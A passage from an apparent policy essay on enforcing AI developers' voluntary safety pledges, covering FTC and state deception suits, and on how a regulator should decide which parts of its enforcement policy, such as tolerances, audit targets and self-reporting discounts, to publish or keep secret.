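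The FTC would also have to show that the commitment mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because its developer made an agreement with the president. The FTC's case would be stronger if a bank or hospital had bought a model after the developer's sales staff cited the model's independent audits.

Even a clear FTC victory would bring little punishment for a first violation. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act of this kind, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its usual way of recovering money through the courts. The agency can get an order, typically lasting 20 years, that in effect makes the voluntary pledge binding, and each later violation of the order can bring a fine of more than $50,000. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

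The larger doubt is whether the FTC would bring the first case. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered a review of earlier FTC investigations so that they would not "unduly burden AI innovation", so the agency seems unlikely to sue a company for breaking a pledge that the president calls only morally binding. States can sue without the FTC's permission. California's suit already relies on OpenAI's safety assurances, and the Florida Attorney General's June complaint uses Florida's own law on deceptive practices. States may therefore use the accord as evidence in their courts, which would give the companies a reason to describe their compliance carefully or say very little about it.

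### What an enforcement policy should publish

An enforcer can limit its discretion by publishing a policy that explains how it will normally respond. The US nuclear regulator does this with its severity levels. Under such a policy, developers can predict most outcomes, outsiders can see when the enforcer departs from its usual practice, and the enforcer can still handle unforeseen cases. How firmly the policy binds the enforcer depends on the legal system. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the EU's highest court held that the Commission may not depart from its published guidelines on fines without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. American agencies usually have more freedom to depart from their policies.

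Developers read the enforcement policy too, and can treat its tolerance as the real limit. British police guidance, for instance, suggests penalties for speeding from 10% plus 2 miles an hour above the limit, which is 79 on a motorway with a limit of 70. A driver who knows this can treat 78 as the limit. An enforcer could keep its tolerance secret, but Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that uncertainty can make people either more careful or less careful.

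Suppose a developer promises to monitor everything its agents do. Each percentage point it leaves unmonitored saves it $1 million, up to ten points, and the regulator fines it $8 million if the shortfall exceeds a tolerance. The tolerance averages five points in each row below. Where the developer knows only a range, it considers every value in the range equally likely.

| What the developer knows about the tolerance | Shortfall it chooses | Expected profit from the shortfall |
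|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 5 points | 5 points | $5 million |
| It is between 3 and 7 points | 3 points | $3 million |
| It is between 0 and 10 points | 10 points | $2 million |

A slightly vague threshold leads the developer to leave a margin for error. If the threshold is too vague, extra monitoring isn't worthwhile, because each additional point costs $1 million and reduces the expected fine by only $0.8 million. Developers that dislike risk might instead monitor far more than is useful, or drop the product. Publishing a narrow range is therefore better than publishing an exact figure or nothing.

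Enforcers also choose whether to announce what auditors will check, a choice the economist Edward Lazear analysed in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). Suppose a developer has ten safeguards that cost $1 million a year each, and auditors have time to check two. If they announce which two, the developer maintains those and neglects the other eight. If they choose at random, each safeguard has a 20% chance of being checked, so the developer maintains all ten if the fine for a missing one is above $5 million and none if it is below. A regulator should therefore keep its checks secret if its fines are large and announce them if its fines are small, so that the developer maintains two safeguards rather than none.

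| Part of the policy | Disclose it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Exactly | Developers have to apply it themselves |
| Severity categories and usual fines | Yes | Larger penalties discourage worse breaches only if developers know about them |
| Discount for self-reporting | Exactly | Few companies will confess for an uncertain reward |
| Standard of proof for a sanction | Yes | Honest developers need to know what protects them |
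| Tolerance for a shortfall in a measured score | As a narrow range | An exact figure becomes a target |
| Timing and content of audits | No, if fines are large | Developers would prepare only for the announced checks |
| Score at which an alert prompts an investigation | No | Developers could stay just below it |

Tax authorities already divide their policies roughly this way. The US Internal Revenue Service publishes the penalties for underpaying tax but keeps secret the formula it uses to pick returns for audit. Regulators can safely announce some tolerances exactly. If a regulator announces a five-day grace period for routine tests, developers may use all five days, but the delay does little harm and the fixed limit avoids arguments.

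Secret thresholds can hide favouritism, since outsiders cannot tell whether the enforcer applies the same one to every company. An independent inspector or a court could check them in private. The enforcer could also publish its decisions afterwards, including decisions not to punish a breach it had found. For the AI Office, that would mean explaining which developers it excused from formal requests and why.
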